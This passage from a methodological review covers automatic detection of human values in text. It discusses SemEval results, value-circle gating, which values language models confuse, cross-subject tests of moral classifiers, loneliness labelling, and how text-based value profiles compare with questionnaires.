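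Most teams gave their programs only the labelled arguments, but five added outside material such as descriptions of the values. For example, Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, also trained their program on annotation instructions and questionnaire items because they expected a subjective concept to need a precise definition. These results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show what the models of the time could learn from a few thousand labelled arguments.

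The 2024 task used the ValuesML corpus of news articles and party manifestos. The task was harder partly because the programs had to label single sentences, most of which express one value or none, and because the values are very unevenly distributed. Scharfbillig and colleagues report that societal security is by far the most common of the 19 values, followed by achievement and conformity to rules, while hedonism, humility and tradition are the rarest. The English version of the corpus, which many researchers use, consists largely of machine translations.

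Scores on this corpus are still low. In February 2026, Yeste and Rosso tested several methods that need little computing power, and their best combinations of programs had macro-F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.35, depending on the group of values being identified. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.56 from 2023, because the texts, the labels and the values being averaged are different.

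### Whether detecting broad groups first helps

Schwartz's circle groups related values, which could make the task easier. A program could first decide whether a sentence expresses conservation, and only then whether the value is security, conformity or tradition. It would have more examples of a broad group to learn from than of a single value, and the first step could prevent some absurd labels. The best English system in the 2024 task, which Yeste and Rosso helped to build, also worked in stages.

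Yeste and Rosso tested this with eight overlapping groups. Four are the familiar ones, such as openness and conservation. The other four come from dividing the circle in half in two ways, into values with a personal or a social focus and into values of growth or self-protection. The program uses the first classifier to filter the labels assigned by the second. If the first finds no conservation in a sentence, for example, the program deletes any label for security, conformity or tradition.

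A gate like this can improve precision, but it can never improve recall. Suppose 100 sentences express tradition and the second classifier finds 50 of them. If the gate is open for 80% of those, the program keeps 40. The gate can't recover the 50 that the second classifier missed. It therefore helps only if it removes enough wrong labels to make up for the correct ones it deletes.

In this test it did not. The table gives the macro-F1 for the values within each group. The first three columns are for trained classifiers, and the last is for Gemma 2, a small language model with 9 billion parameters, prompted with instructions and, where this helped, a few examples.

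| Group of values | One classifier, no gate | With a gate | Several classifiers together | Instructed Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.286 | 0.271 | 0.303 | 0.191 |
| Self-protection | 0.321 | 0.306 | 0.342 | 0.220 |
| Social focus | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.345 | 0.230 |
| Personal focus | 0.305 | 0.287 | 0.317 | 0.198 |
| Openness to change | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| Conservation | 0.301 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.230 |
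| Self-transcendence | 0.302 | 0.307 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.338 | 0.320 | 0.337 | 0.221 |

The gate lowered the score in seven of the eight groups. Most of the differences are small, and Yeste and Rosso, who trained each classifier only once, advise caution about differences of one or two points. But in statistical tests, the ungated classifier was significantly better in several groups, and the gated one in none. This is probably because the broad groups are also hard to detect. Their best F1 scores ranged from 0.42 for openness and conservation to 0.58 for growth and self-protection, and a gate that is wrong so often will delete many correct labels.

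A different gate, which first filtered out sentences it classed as expressing no value, left the score for growth and self-protection unchanged at 0.58 over all the sentences in the final test. In preliminary tests the score had risen from 0.58 to 0.77, but the higher figure covered only the sentences that the gate had let through. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking whether they cover every text or only those that passed an earlier step.

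Tuning the threshold for each value and averaging several classifiers were both more reliable. In the paper's main example, personal and social focus, tuning raised the plain classifier's score only from 0.41 to 0.43. According to the abstract, tuning raised it to 0.57, but the detailed results show that this score came from tuned classifiers with additional inputs, such as word counts from dictionaries. For openness and conservation, tuning lowered the plain classifier's score from 0.42 to 0.38.

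The results for Gemma 2 are weak evidence about larger models. Yeste and Rosso chose models that fit on one modest graphics card, used a single style of prompt, and say that the scores are not an upper limit. The test also does not settle whether the circle could help if applied less strictly, for example by making a label less probable without ruling it out.

The circle may be a poor guide to which labels occur together in this corpus. Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated how often pairs of values appear in the same sentence compared with chance, where 1 means as often as chance. Conformity and tradition, which are neighbours in Schwartz's theory, score only 0.33, while conformity and self-direction, which are opposites, score 0.64. The highest score, 2.41, is for tradition and hedonism, which the team attributes to sentences about festivals and national celebrations.

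The annotation rules explain part of this. Annotators were supposed to choose the dominant value when they were in doubt, and doubt is most likely between neighbouring values, so choosing one usually meant dropping the other. A program trained on these labels would learn that a sentence about tradition is unlikely to also express conformity, even though people who value one tend to value the other.

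### What poor sentence labels can still show

A program that mislabels many individual sentences may still be useful for large collections of text, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. Scharfbillig and colleagues used the winning program from the 2024 task to label party manifestos from seven European countries and averaged the results by type of party. Liberal parties scored highest on self-direction and achievement, conservative parties on tradition, and nationalist and radical-right parties on power and conformity. Ecological parties stood out for the protection of nature.

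These results are plausible, and the team treats them as tentative support for the quality of the labels, but the evidence is limited. Ecological parties write about nature more than other parties do, so a program could produce the result for them just by recognising the topic. The program had also trained on labelled excerpts from manifestos of the same period, so some of the texts may have overlapped with its training data. A better test would be whether it can distinguish two parties that write about the same topic but care about different things.

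The errors must also largely cancel out for averaging to help. If a program regularly mistakes one value for another, a larger collection makes the wrong total look more certain.

### Which values language models confuse

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, looked for such regular mistakes. They gave 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, to 21 language models. They excluded one model that often failed to give a usable answer, which left 20. Each model had to name the value a text most clearly expressed, then a second and a third choice. The prompt named the ten values but gave no definitions or examples, and the models couldn't answer that a text expressed no value.

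The correct value came first in 68.3% of cases and among the top three in 89.2%. Guessing would give 10% and 30%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, put the correct value first in 85.9% of cases, and the next best, Qwen3.6-27B, in 80.6%.

Ordinary texts would probably be harder to label than those in the test, because the researchers selected clear ones. They began with 70,649 texts, mostly messages on sensitive topics and messages that an earlier project had classified as inappropriate. ValueLlama, a language model specialised in measuring values, labelled them all. GPT-4.1-mini then independently labelled 43,165 of them, and the two models chose the same value for 14,516, about a third. From these, the researchers took the 100 texts with the highest scores for each value, limiting how many could come from one source. The test therefore excluded texts on which the models disagreed, which are likely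 to be the ambiguous ones.

The selection was stricter for some values than for others. The two models agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled as power and 55% of those it had labelled as tradition, but on only 20% for self-direction and 19% for stimulation. The 100 texts for stimulation are therefore probably less typical of how people express that value than the 100 texts for power.

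### The human check

Machines had assigned the reference labels, so the team had people check them. Twelve annotators labelled the texts without knowing the machine-assigned labels, and they could consult definitions and examples as they worked. Two annotators labelled each text. At least one chose the reference label for 950 of the 1,000 texts, and both did for 611.

The 95% figure makes the labels look better than they are, because a label passed if either of two annotators chose it. Individually, the annotators chose the reference label 78.1% of the time, and they agreed with each other on 62.4% of the texts (a kappa of 0.58). It follows that the annotators agreed with each other but not with the machines on only about 13 texts. Clear mistakes in the reference labels therefore seem rare, and most of the doubtful cases are texts that people read differently.

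Wrong labels do not seem to be the main cause of the models' errors. On the 611 texts where two people and two machines agreed on the label, the models put the correct value first in 70.6% of cases on average, compared with 68.3% for the full set. If wrong labels were the main cause, the score should have risen much further.

The best model matched the reference labels 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for individual people. This doesn't show that it is better than people at identifying values, because two other language models had selected both the texts and the labels, and the best model may tend to label texts as they do. A fair comparison would use texts that people had selected and labelled first.

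### Neighbours and one-way errors

Of the models' 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% were neighbours of the correct value on Schwartz's circle. Some models overuse certain labels, which could by itself produce this pattern. To test this, the team reshuffled each model's wrong answers 10,000 times, keeping the number of errors for each value and the number of times the model had wrongly used each label the same. After reshuffling, only 24.4% of the errors were neighbours, so overused labels alone do not explain the pattern.

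When a model wrongly chose a neighbouring value, the correct value was its second or third choice 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors. The models often identified roughly what a text was about but ranked two similar values in the wrong order. A project could therefore have a model suggest three values and a person choose among them, though the person might accept the first suggestion too readily.

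Stimulation and hedonism were mistaken for each other about equally often in both directions, as would be expected if two values were simply hard to tell apart. Most of the other common confusions ran in one direction.

| Value in the text | Value the models chose | How often | Opposite error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
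| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

To explain these errors, Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts on which at least half of the models had made the same mistake. In 23 of them, the models had treated concern for everyone as kindness between individuals. For example, they would treat a demand that all patients have equal access to treatment as a story about helping the sick. Even if the Dutch citizen was writing on behalf of old people in general, a model might label the answer as benevolence.

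When the models mislabelled tradition, they classified inherited customs as obedience. For example, they would classify keeping a fast because one's grandparents did as following a rule. When they mislabelled conformity, they classified the rule by its purpose, so they would treat "Visitors must wear a mask" as a statement about safety.

Mislabelling security as power was also among the models' most distinctive errors, occurring more than four times as often as it did under reshuffling. The models mistook protective control for a wish to dominate. In a debate about lockdowns, this error could lead a policymaker to think that citizens who want the government to keep nursing homes shut to protect the residents like authority for its own sake.

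Some of these mistakes may come from the names of the values. In everyday English, "benevolence" covers kindness to anyone, which is broader than Schwartz's definition. A model that used the everyday meaning would make the most common error. The human annotators had Schwartz's definitions in front of them, but the models did not. Repeating the test with definitions would show how many of the mistakes come from the names. Chetvergov and colleagues say they have not tried this, nor have they tried other prompts, other languages or letting models choose several values.

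### What the errors do to a count

For universalism, the average model had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.48. When it labelled a text as universalism it was usually right, but it missed more than half of the texts that expressed the value. As a result, universalism made up 5.8% of the models' answers, although it was the correct answer for 10% of the texts. Tradition was also underrepresented, but less so, at 6.7% of answers. Among the four broad groups of values, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0 and self-transcendence by 1.8.

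A researcher who knows how often a model makes each error could correct the totals. But the researcher needs the error rates of the specific model used, because the models differed greatly. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families, so one version's error rates don't reliably predict the next version's. The rates also depend on the texts, so a correction based on these selected Russian messages might not suit Dutch answers about lockdowns.

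The 20 models did not include the strongest ones of 2026, and a brief search found no test of those against values that people had labelled. Stronger models may well make fewer of these mistakes, particularly if the prompt contains definitions, but researchers will still have to check them on a sample of their own labelled texts. Checking rare values takes many labelled texts. If a value occurs in 2% of the texts, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 examples, and a measured recall of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

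## Testing a labeller on subjects it was not trained on

A researcher whose labeller (any program that assigns human values to texts) works well on lockdown opinions may want to use it on another subject, such as energy policy. The usual test is to split one collection of texts at random, train the labeller on perhaps 90% of them and score it on the rest. The score gives little indication of how well the labeller will work on a new subject.

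### Why a random split flatters

In the Dutch Covid consultation, everybody commented on the same eight options in the same week. Many of them wrote more than one explanation, so a random split would often put one person's explanations in both the training and test sets. A classifier that had only learned to label anything about nursing homes as *mental health* would score well, because many of the test texts would also mention nursing homes. That score is a fair guide to how the classifier would do on the remaining lockdown opinions, but not on opinions about energy, which don't mention nursing homes.

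A better test is to train the labeller on several subjects, score it on one left out of training, and repeat this with each subject in turn. The score needs a comparison on the same test texts, because the left-out subject may be harder than the others. The most useful comparison is with a labeller that also trained on other texts about that subject. The difference between the two scores is roughly the effect of leaving the subject out of training. Comparing the labeller with a program that gives every text the most common label also helps, since a labeller that scores no higher is useless.

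### Seven subjects on Twitter

Liscio and co-workers ran this test in 2022 on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a collection of 35,108 tweets. Its seven subjects are Black Lives Matter, the counter-slogan All Lives Matter, protests in Baltimore, the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement, Hurricane Sandy, and hate speech. Annotators labelled the tweets with the virtues and vices of moral foundations theory, such as care and harm, or as nonmoral. A label counted if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it, and tweets without such a label counted as nonmoral.

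The team used BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still a good example for such tests. The team left out each subject in turn and trained a classifier in four ways. The table gives the average F1 scores. Weighted F1 gives common labels more influence than macro-F1 does.

| Trained on | Left-out subject, macro-F1 | Left-out subject, weighted | Other six, macro-F1 | Other six, weighted |
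|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other six | 0.451 | 0.648 | 0.661 | 0.734 |
| The left-out subject only | 0.467 | 0.731 | 0.307 | 0.533 |
| The other six, then the left-out subject | 0.542 | 0.742 | 0.549 | 0.662 |
| All seven at once | 0.533 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.733 |
| Nothing (always "nonmoral") | 0.056 | 0.460 | 0.059 | 0.459 |

In the first row, macro-F1 falls by 0.21, from 0.661 on familiar subjects to 0.451 on an unfamiliar one. Unfamiliarity accounts for only about 0.08 of that drop, because a classifier trained on all seven subjects reached just 0.533 on the same tweets. Much of the rest comes from subjects with few examples of some values. The hate speech tweets include only four labelled fairness and five labelled purity, and no classifier scored above 0.10 on that subject.

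On hate speech and the Baltimore protests, the classifier trained on the other six subjects had a lower weighted score than the program that always answers "nonmoral". For hate speech, the classifier scored 0.839 and the program scored 0.922. The classifier had been trained on subjects in which people often express values, and it kept labelling texts as expressing values on these two subjects, where the annotators had found hardly any.

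When the classifier had already learned from the other six subjects, adding a tenth of the new subject's tweets, or about 500, to its training raised macro-F1 by 0.06. Adding 90% raised it by 0.09. With the 500 tweets, it did about as well as a classifier trained only on 90% of the new subject's tweets.

The extra training also made the classifier worse at the old subjects, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Macro-F1 on the other six fell from 0.661 to 0.549 on average, and by 0.25 when the new subject was hate speech. Even training on the 500 tweets lowered it by 0.07. Training on all seven subjects at once avoided the loss and did about as well on the new subject. A researcher who still has the old texts should therefore mix them with the new ones and train again from the start.

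### Which errors recurred

On the left-out subject, 35% of the classifier's errors were labelling a tweet nonmoral when it expressed a value. Another 32% were assigning a value to a nonmoral tweet, and 30% were choosing a value from the wrong foundation. The classifier seldom mistook a virtue for the opposite vice. When it was trained on one subject and labelled the other six, missed values rose to 42% of errors, so narrow training could make people seem to care about fewer things than they do.

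Liscio also compared the classifier's errors with the individual annotators' labels. In 60% of the errors on a left-out subject, at least one annotator had chosen the same label as the classifier, and he concludes that most of the errors are not severe. This standard is lenient, because nearly every tweet had three to five annotators and a mistake by only one of them could match the classifier's error. Comparing the two training conditions is more informative. The classifier made more errors when the subject was new to it, and 40% of those errors matched no annotator's label, compared with 26% when it had trained on all seven subjects.

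*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) points out that all seven subjects come from one Twitter dataset. The study did not test the classifier on longer texts, another platform or different annotation rules, so it probably understates how much a score can fall.

### Comparing the words behind the labels

A low score on a new subject does not show why the classifier made mistakes. In 2023, Liscio and co-workers proposed Tomea, a method that compares which words influence a classifier's labels in two subjects.

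Tomea starts with one classifier for each subject. For every word in a tweet, a technique called SHAP estimates how much the word raises or lowers the probability of a given value, by comparing predictions with and without it. Tomea adds up these effects over all the tweets and combines forms of the same word. The result is a word list for each value in each subject, with a number for each word's influence. Tomea puts the numbers on a common scale and compares the words that occur in both lists. If a₁ to aₙ are the influences of the n shared words in one subject and b₁ to bₙ their influences in the other, the distance for one value is

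m = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²] / n

The distance between two subjects combines the distances for all ten virtues and vices:

d = √(m₁² + … + m₁₀²)

Dividing by n is meant to give smaller distances to subjects that share many words. If two pairs of subjects differ equally per word, but one pair shares four times as many words, that pair's distance is half as large. A small distance can therefore reflect people talking about similar things as well as expressing a value in similar words.

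Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter are among the closest pairs of subjects. "Equality" strongly suggests fairness in both. But the influential words for subversion, the vice opposed to authority, include "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio interprets this as one side condemning subversion and the other encouraging it. A classifier that had learned only "overthrow" and "mayhem" could easily miss a tweet that praises defiance. He cautions that more data could change these examples.

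To test the distances, 159 crowd workers looked at the ten most influential words for one value in each of three subjects, and judged which of two subjects was more like the third. The average rank correlation between their answers and Tomea's distances was 0.40. The correlation was 0.74 for fairness but −0.05 for purity, so for some values the distances were unrelated to the workers' judgments. The workers saw only ten words per list, while the distances use thousands.

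The distance between two subjects also had a correlation of −0.79 with how well a classifier trained on one did on the other, but this figure depends heavily on two subjects, hate speech and the Baltimore protests. Both are far from most other subjects and have low scores, at least partly because they have so few labelled values. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.3, so Tomea is more useful for finding suspicious words than for deciding whether a labeller will work on a new subject.

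### From Twitter to Reddit

More recent work tests labellers across platforms. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) still uses BERT and a smaller version of it, but its results show why an overall score is not enough. The table gives BERT's F1 scores on Reddit comments.

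| Label | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Care | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Fairness | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Nonmoral | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| All labels pooled | 0.685 | 0.624 |

The pooled score drops by only 0.06 because most comments are nonmoral and the classifier still recognises those. But it barely detects the values themselves, finding only 4% of the comments that express care and 1% of those that express authority.

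Part of this collapse may come from the labels. The Twitter corpus labels care and harm separately, but the Reddit collection has no harm label, so its annotators presumably filed complaints about harm under care. Naranbat and colleagues left out tweets with harm or any other label missing from the Reddit collection, and the Twitter classifier had never learned to label such complaints as care. This would also explain why training on Reddit and testing on Twitter went much better, with an F1 of 0.46 for care. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which introduced the Reddit collection, reported encouraging results for transfer between the two collections but warned that they come from different periods. A researcher should check that a label means the same thing in both collections before blaming the labeller for a low score.

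### Language models that work from instructions

A language model that only follows instructions has not been trained to label texts on a particular subject, so it might handle new subjects better. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MoVa* by instructing GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, to label 16 collections that include tweets, news, debate arguments and psychologists' scenarios. A smaller classifier trained on tweets, news and Reddit comments did better than GPT-4o-mini on texts of those kinds. GPT-4o-mini did better on three of four collections of other kinds; the exception was a set of arguments from debate websites.

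The team also trained GPT-4o-mini further on the tweets, news and Reddit comments. Training on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse at other kinds of text. Training on 30,000 improved it on most foundations, but the model without extra training still did best in 12 of the 20 combinations of a foundation and a collection. Labelled examples from the wrong subject may be worse than none, which is consistent with Liscio's study, where the 500 tweets that helped came from the new subject.

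Asking about all five foundations in one prompt gave better labels than asking about each separately, apparently because the answer for one foundation helps with the others. This contradicts the advice to ask about one value at a time, though that advice concerned a list of 54 values.

Chen and colleagues also used the arguments that Kiesel and colleagues had collected from the United States, Africa, China and India. DeepSeek-V3 did better on the three non-American sets than a BERT classifier trained on the American set. This tests the model on subjects and sources from other countries, but hardly tests it on other cultures' values. The crowd workers who labelled all four sets lived in the United States, so a high score means that the model labels an Indian argument as Americans do. The three non-American sets are also small, with 50 to 100 arguments each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge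 that their data are mainly English and their theories mainly Western.

Text in other languages can be translated into English before labelling, but translation errors may affect the labels. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) tests classifiers on the machine-translated English version of ValuesML and warns that its findings may not hold for other languages, even within that collection. The paper mentions no study that measures how translation errors affect value detection. A project can measure this by having bilingual annotators label the same sample in both languages.

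Public collections are also an imperfect test of how a language model handles new subjects, because its original training may have included the texts and even the labels. A project can avoid this problem by labelling fresh opinions itself.

### When "independence" changes its meaning

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on lockdown opinions, using the second Axies group's list of Covid values. The list defines *autonomy* as being able to make your own decisions and take responsibility for them. In lockdown opinions, people who write about being independent usually mean that they want to decide for themselves whom they visit, so the classifier learns to associate the word "independent" with *autonomy*.

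The researcher then uses the classifier on energy policy. One resident writes, "We should store our own power and be independent of foreign gas." The classifier assigns *autonomy* with high confidence, because "independent" never referred to supply in the lockdown opinions it was trained on. The right label is *energy independence*, from the first group's energy list, defined as having a source of energy without relying on external providers. The resident might still support the municipality forcing everyone to install a battery, which would limit individual choice.

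The figures below are invented. They describe 200 opinions about energy that people have labelled by hand, and show how many the classifier labels as *autonomy*.

| What the opinion expresses | Opinions | Labelled *autonomy* |
|---|---|---|
| Personal freedom | 20 | 18 |
| Energy independence | 40 | 30 |
| Neither | 140 | 2 |

The classifier finds 90% of the opinions about personal freedom, and 83% of its decisions about *autonomy* are right. But only 18 of the 50 opinions it labels *autonomy* are about personal freedom, a precision of 0.36. From a report based on these labels, the municipality would conclude that a quarter of residents are concerned about their personal freedom, when the true figure is a tenth. The report would also omit energy independence, because that value isn't on the Covid list.

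A language model could make the same mistake if the researcher reused the lockdown prompt. It would probably label this opinion correctly if the prompt included both values and their defining goals.

### Checks before use

The first check is to have at least two people label a small random sample from the new subject, perhaps 200 texts, before they see the machine's labels. A low score for the machine means little if the people can't agree with each other either. They could easily disagree about "independence", which one of the groups that made the energy lists used as a keyword for *freedom* and the other listed under *community*. The annotators should also be free to write down values missing from the list.

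The researcher should then calculate precision and recall for each value and note how many examples each figure is based on. Two hundred texts are enough to reveal a precision of 0.36 for a common value, but too few for rare values. To get a rough estimate of precision for a rare value, the researcher can read 50 texts that the machine has labelled with it. Finding missed values is harder and requires reading texts that the machine has labelled with other values or none.

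The last check is to read the errors and sort them by cause. In the invented sample, 30 of the 32 wrong *autonomy* labels concern energy supply, so the researcher should add a value that covers it, with some examples. If the errors had no common cause, adding more examples from the new subject would be better. After any change, the researcher needs to test the labeller again on a second sample, because the corrections will fit the first one too well.

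## From a labelled text to a claim about its writer

A labeller that passes these checks still only labels texts, but its users usually want to learn about the writers. A correct label of *mental health* shows that an answer invokes mental health, but not that the writer is lonely or considers mental health important. In each of the invented examples below, only one of these three claims is true. The second column contains facts that a reader of the text would not know.

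| Text | Writer | Text invokes mental health | Writer is lonely | Writer holds mental health important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the terraces, for the sake of our mental health." | A sociable bar owner who only cares about his takings | Yes | No | No |
| "Nobody has rung me since March." | A widower who misses company but thinks people fuss too much about feelings | No | Yes | No |
| "The shops should open on Saturdays." | A crisis-line volunteer with a large, close family | No | No | Yes |

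An annotator can decide whether a text invokes mental health from the text and the value's definition alone. Judging whether the writer is lonely is harder, because loneliness depends on what the writer wants. *Why Are We Lonely?* (Kim, Paek and colleagues, 2026) cites a common definition of loneliness as having fewer or less close relationships than one would like. Someone who writes "Nobody has rung me since March" could be glad of the quiet, and so not be lonely by this definition. Finding out what somebody holds important requires knowing what they care about in many situations, which a sentence about shop hours doesn't show.

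### Detecting lonely writers

*LonXplain* (Garg, Saxena and colleagues, 2023), an early dataset for labelling loneliness, contains about 3,520 posts from two Reddit forums, one on depression and one on suicidal thoughts. Three postgraduate students marked whether each post showed loneliness, agreeing with a kappa of 0.72, and experts marked the words that showed it, usually about four. Loneliness was present in 55% of the posts. The best classifier, a small neural network of a kind that language models have since replaced, was right 78% of the time.

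That kappa is well above the 0.49 that Kiesel and colleagues reported for values. The students had only one yes-or-no question to answer, and a clinical psychologist, a rehabilitation counsellor and a computer scientist had written rules for the doubtful cases. But the rules also changed what the label means. If a writer was lonely before Christmas and is now celebrating New Year with friends, the post counts as lonely, because the psychologist thought the person might still be at risk. Missing a former partner counts too, while a furious row with a husband doesn't. The students agreed on whether a post met these rules, but nobody asked the writers how they felt, so neither the kappa nor the 78% measures how often the label is true of a person.

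Kim and colleagues used a more detailed scheme in their April 2026 study of people who care for a sick relative or friend. With the help of three nursing professors, they adapted the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate 20 statements about themselves, so that a reader could answer for the writer. They dropped five statements that an outsider can't easily judge and put the rest in the third person, for example "The author is unhappy doing so many things alone." The reader answers "yes" if the post contains explicit evidence for the statement, "no" if it contains evidence against it, and "not judgeable" otherwise. A "yes" adds one point, a "no" subtracts one, and "not judgeable" adds nothing. The team treated a total of 7 or more out of 15 as high loneliness.

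The language model GPT-5 applied this scale to posts from caregivers' forums and from forums on loneliness and mental health. To check its labels, one student labelled 29 posts from the caregivers' forums and 31 from the other forums. The table shows how often GPT-5 and the student gave the same label.

| Answer | Caregivers' posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76% | 88% |
| Not judgeable | 79% | 73% |
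| No | 63% | 47% |
| All answers | 76% | 80% |

Because only one student labelled the posts, we can't tell how far people would agree on these labels. The paper reports a kappa of 0.84 between experts only for facts such as the caregiver's age and the patient's diagnosis. The team had also chosen the 60 posts because an earlier prompt had scored them as very lonely, so the check can't measure how often GPT-5 mistakes a contented writer for a lonely one. GPT-5's weakness on "no" suggests that it could make this mistake.

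GPT-5 can also miss lonely writers. Among the 29 caregivers' posts, the student's median score was 8 and GPT-5's was 6. The student scored at least half of the posts above the threshold of 7, while GPT-5 scored at least half below it.

Adding up the answers also loses information, because a total of zero can mean that a post has seven signs of loneliness and seven against it, or no evidence at all. A very lonely person who writes about something else will get a low score. Of the 28,351 caregivers' posts, 387 (1.4%) passed all the filters and the threshold, which doesn't measure the share of caregivers who are lonely. Kim and colleagues warn against using the method to assess individuals.

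Even a correct loneliness label does not show what the writer wants. In the posts that passed, caregivers' loneliness came most often from feeling abandoned by people they already knew, while 74% of the other posts mentioned having too few relationships or too little contact. A caregiver might want practical help while someone else might want new friends, and either might care more about something other than their own well-being.

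### Values in free text and in questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure people's values with a questionnaire, so an obvious way to test a value profile drawn from text is to compare it with the questionnaire results. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, also asked which of the two better predicts what people do. They had 767 people write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The same people completed Schwartz's survey, rating the importance of 57 items.

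Software then grouped words that tend to occur together. This produced 16 themes from the essays on values, such as faith, honesty and work, and 27 from the essays on behaviour, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it. The value themes correlated with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the survey's ten values correlated with only 6.

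These correlations are weak. The team counted any that explained at least 1% of the differences between people, which means a correlation of at least about 0.1. With 767 people, chance alone would produce two or three of these for the value themes and one or two for the survey, so chance does not explain the gap. The method might explain it, because each person wrote both essays on the same occasion and both were scored by the same kind of word count. Somebody with family on their mind will mention it in both essays, but such writing habits can't strengthen the survey's correlations. The study therefore shows that free text was better than the survey at predicting the behaviour people described, which may differ from what they did.

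The team found a similar advantage for free text in the Facebook updates of 130,828 people. They removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, but they still measured both values and behaviour from the same updates.

One participant's essay shows how few words can produce a high score. Boyd and colleagues print it as an example of clear values that the survey missed. The writer scored 4.76% on the work theme, against an average of 1.10%, but the essay has only 84 words, so the score comes from four of them. Judging by the theme's listed words, these are "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in "hoping for the best". The survey did show that the writer rated power far below their other values. The essay doesn't mention power, and few people would list what they don't care about when asked for their values.

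Borenstein and colleagues used their models for presence and stance to compare text with surveys for whole communities. They averaged the models' outputs over up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 11,616 forums. The presence model ranked posts by how strongly they related to a value, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the annotators' combined rankings. The stance model reached an F1 score of 0.72 on human-labelled posts.

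Across the forums of the 50 American states, the presence of tradition correlated at 0.55 with a survey of how conservative each state is, and at 0.63 with a survey of how religious it is. But these figures don't account for stance, so they may only show that people in religious states talk about religion more. Across 32 countries, the correlation between all ten values and the results of Schwartz's questionnaire averaged −0.03. Neither result could support a claim about one person, since many residents of a traditional state aren't traditional themselves.

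### Do people with different values disagree more?

van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, did build profiles of individuals. They collected up to 1,000 recent posts and comments from each of about 19,000 Reddit users, had a classifier label them with Schwartz's ten values, and counted the labels. A profile consists of each value's share of a user's total. The team then took pairs of users whose exchanges annotators had marked as agreement or disagreement, and tested whether the profiles of those who disagreed were less alike.

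The team ran 100 tests, varying the forum, the similarity measure and the minimum number of value mentions. For each test, it calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if disagreeing users have less similar profiles than if there is no difference. Most tests favoured no difference. Six had a Bayes factor above 3, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously, and five of those came from the forum on Black Lives Matter. A few such results could occur by chance in 100 tests.

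The way the team built the profiles could hide a real connection. The classifier also did not account for stance, so a devout user and a militant atheist could have similar profiles. Stimulation, the wish for excitement and novelty, was one of the two most common values in all five forums, including those on Brexit and climate change. The classifier probably assigns this label too often. Borenstein and colleagues point out that nobody had tested it on Reddit text.

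But people with the same values can disagree. Two people may both want to keep nursing-home residents safe but disagree about whether visitors endanger them. When van der Meer and colleagues read through cases that went against their hypothesis, they found exchanges like this, and others that were about facts and hardly involved values.

In a second experiment, 26 people completed a Schwartz questionnaire and said whether they agreed with each of 22 comments. The team compared each person's questionnaire with the profile of each comment's author. Most results were inconclusive, which is unsurprising with at most 26 judgements per comment. The experiment did not test the profiles directly by comparing a person's text-based profile with the same person's questionnaire. The team calls for data that would make this possible.

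### What a weak correlation means

When a profile from text hardly correlates with a questionnaire, it is tempting to conclude that one of them is wrong. But two noisy measures of the same thing will also correlate weakly. In standard measurement theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the text profile × reliability of the questionnaire)

Reliability here means how well a measure correlates with itself when repeated on the same people. Suppose the true correlation between the text profile and the questionnaire is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.8. The observed correlation is then only 0.34, within the 0.1 to 0.4 range that the Personal Values Dictionary reached for most values.

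When value profiles drawn from people's texts correlate weakly with their questionnaire answers, a researcher can look for the cause. If profiles based on human labels of the same texts match the questionnaire much better than the machine's profiles do, the model is labelling the texts badly. If the labels are good but profiles from two random halves of a person's texts differ widely, there is too little text. If people's answers change when they repeat the questionnaire after a few weeks, the questionnaire is unreliable. If none of these problems is present, the text and the questionnaire are measuring different things, and both may be accurate.

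In the comparison of 32 countries, any mismatch between the posts and the survey could have many causes. Reddit users differ from the people who took the survey, the team had to translate many posts into English, and the model made mistakes. Boyd and colleagues' study is easier to interpret because the same people took the survey and wrote the essays. Short essays and crude word counts must have weakened the correlations, but the tasks also differed, since people rated goals that Schwartz had chosen in the survey and wrote whatever came to mind in the essay.

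### Why silence is not opposition

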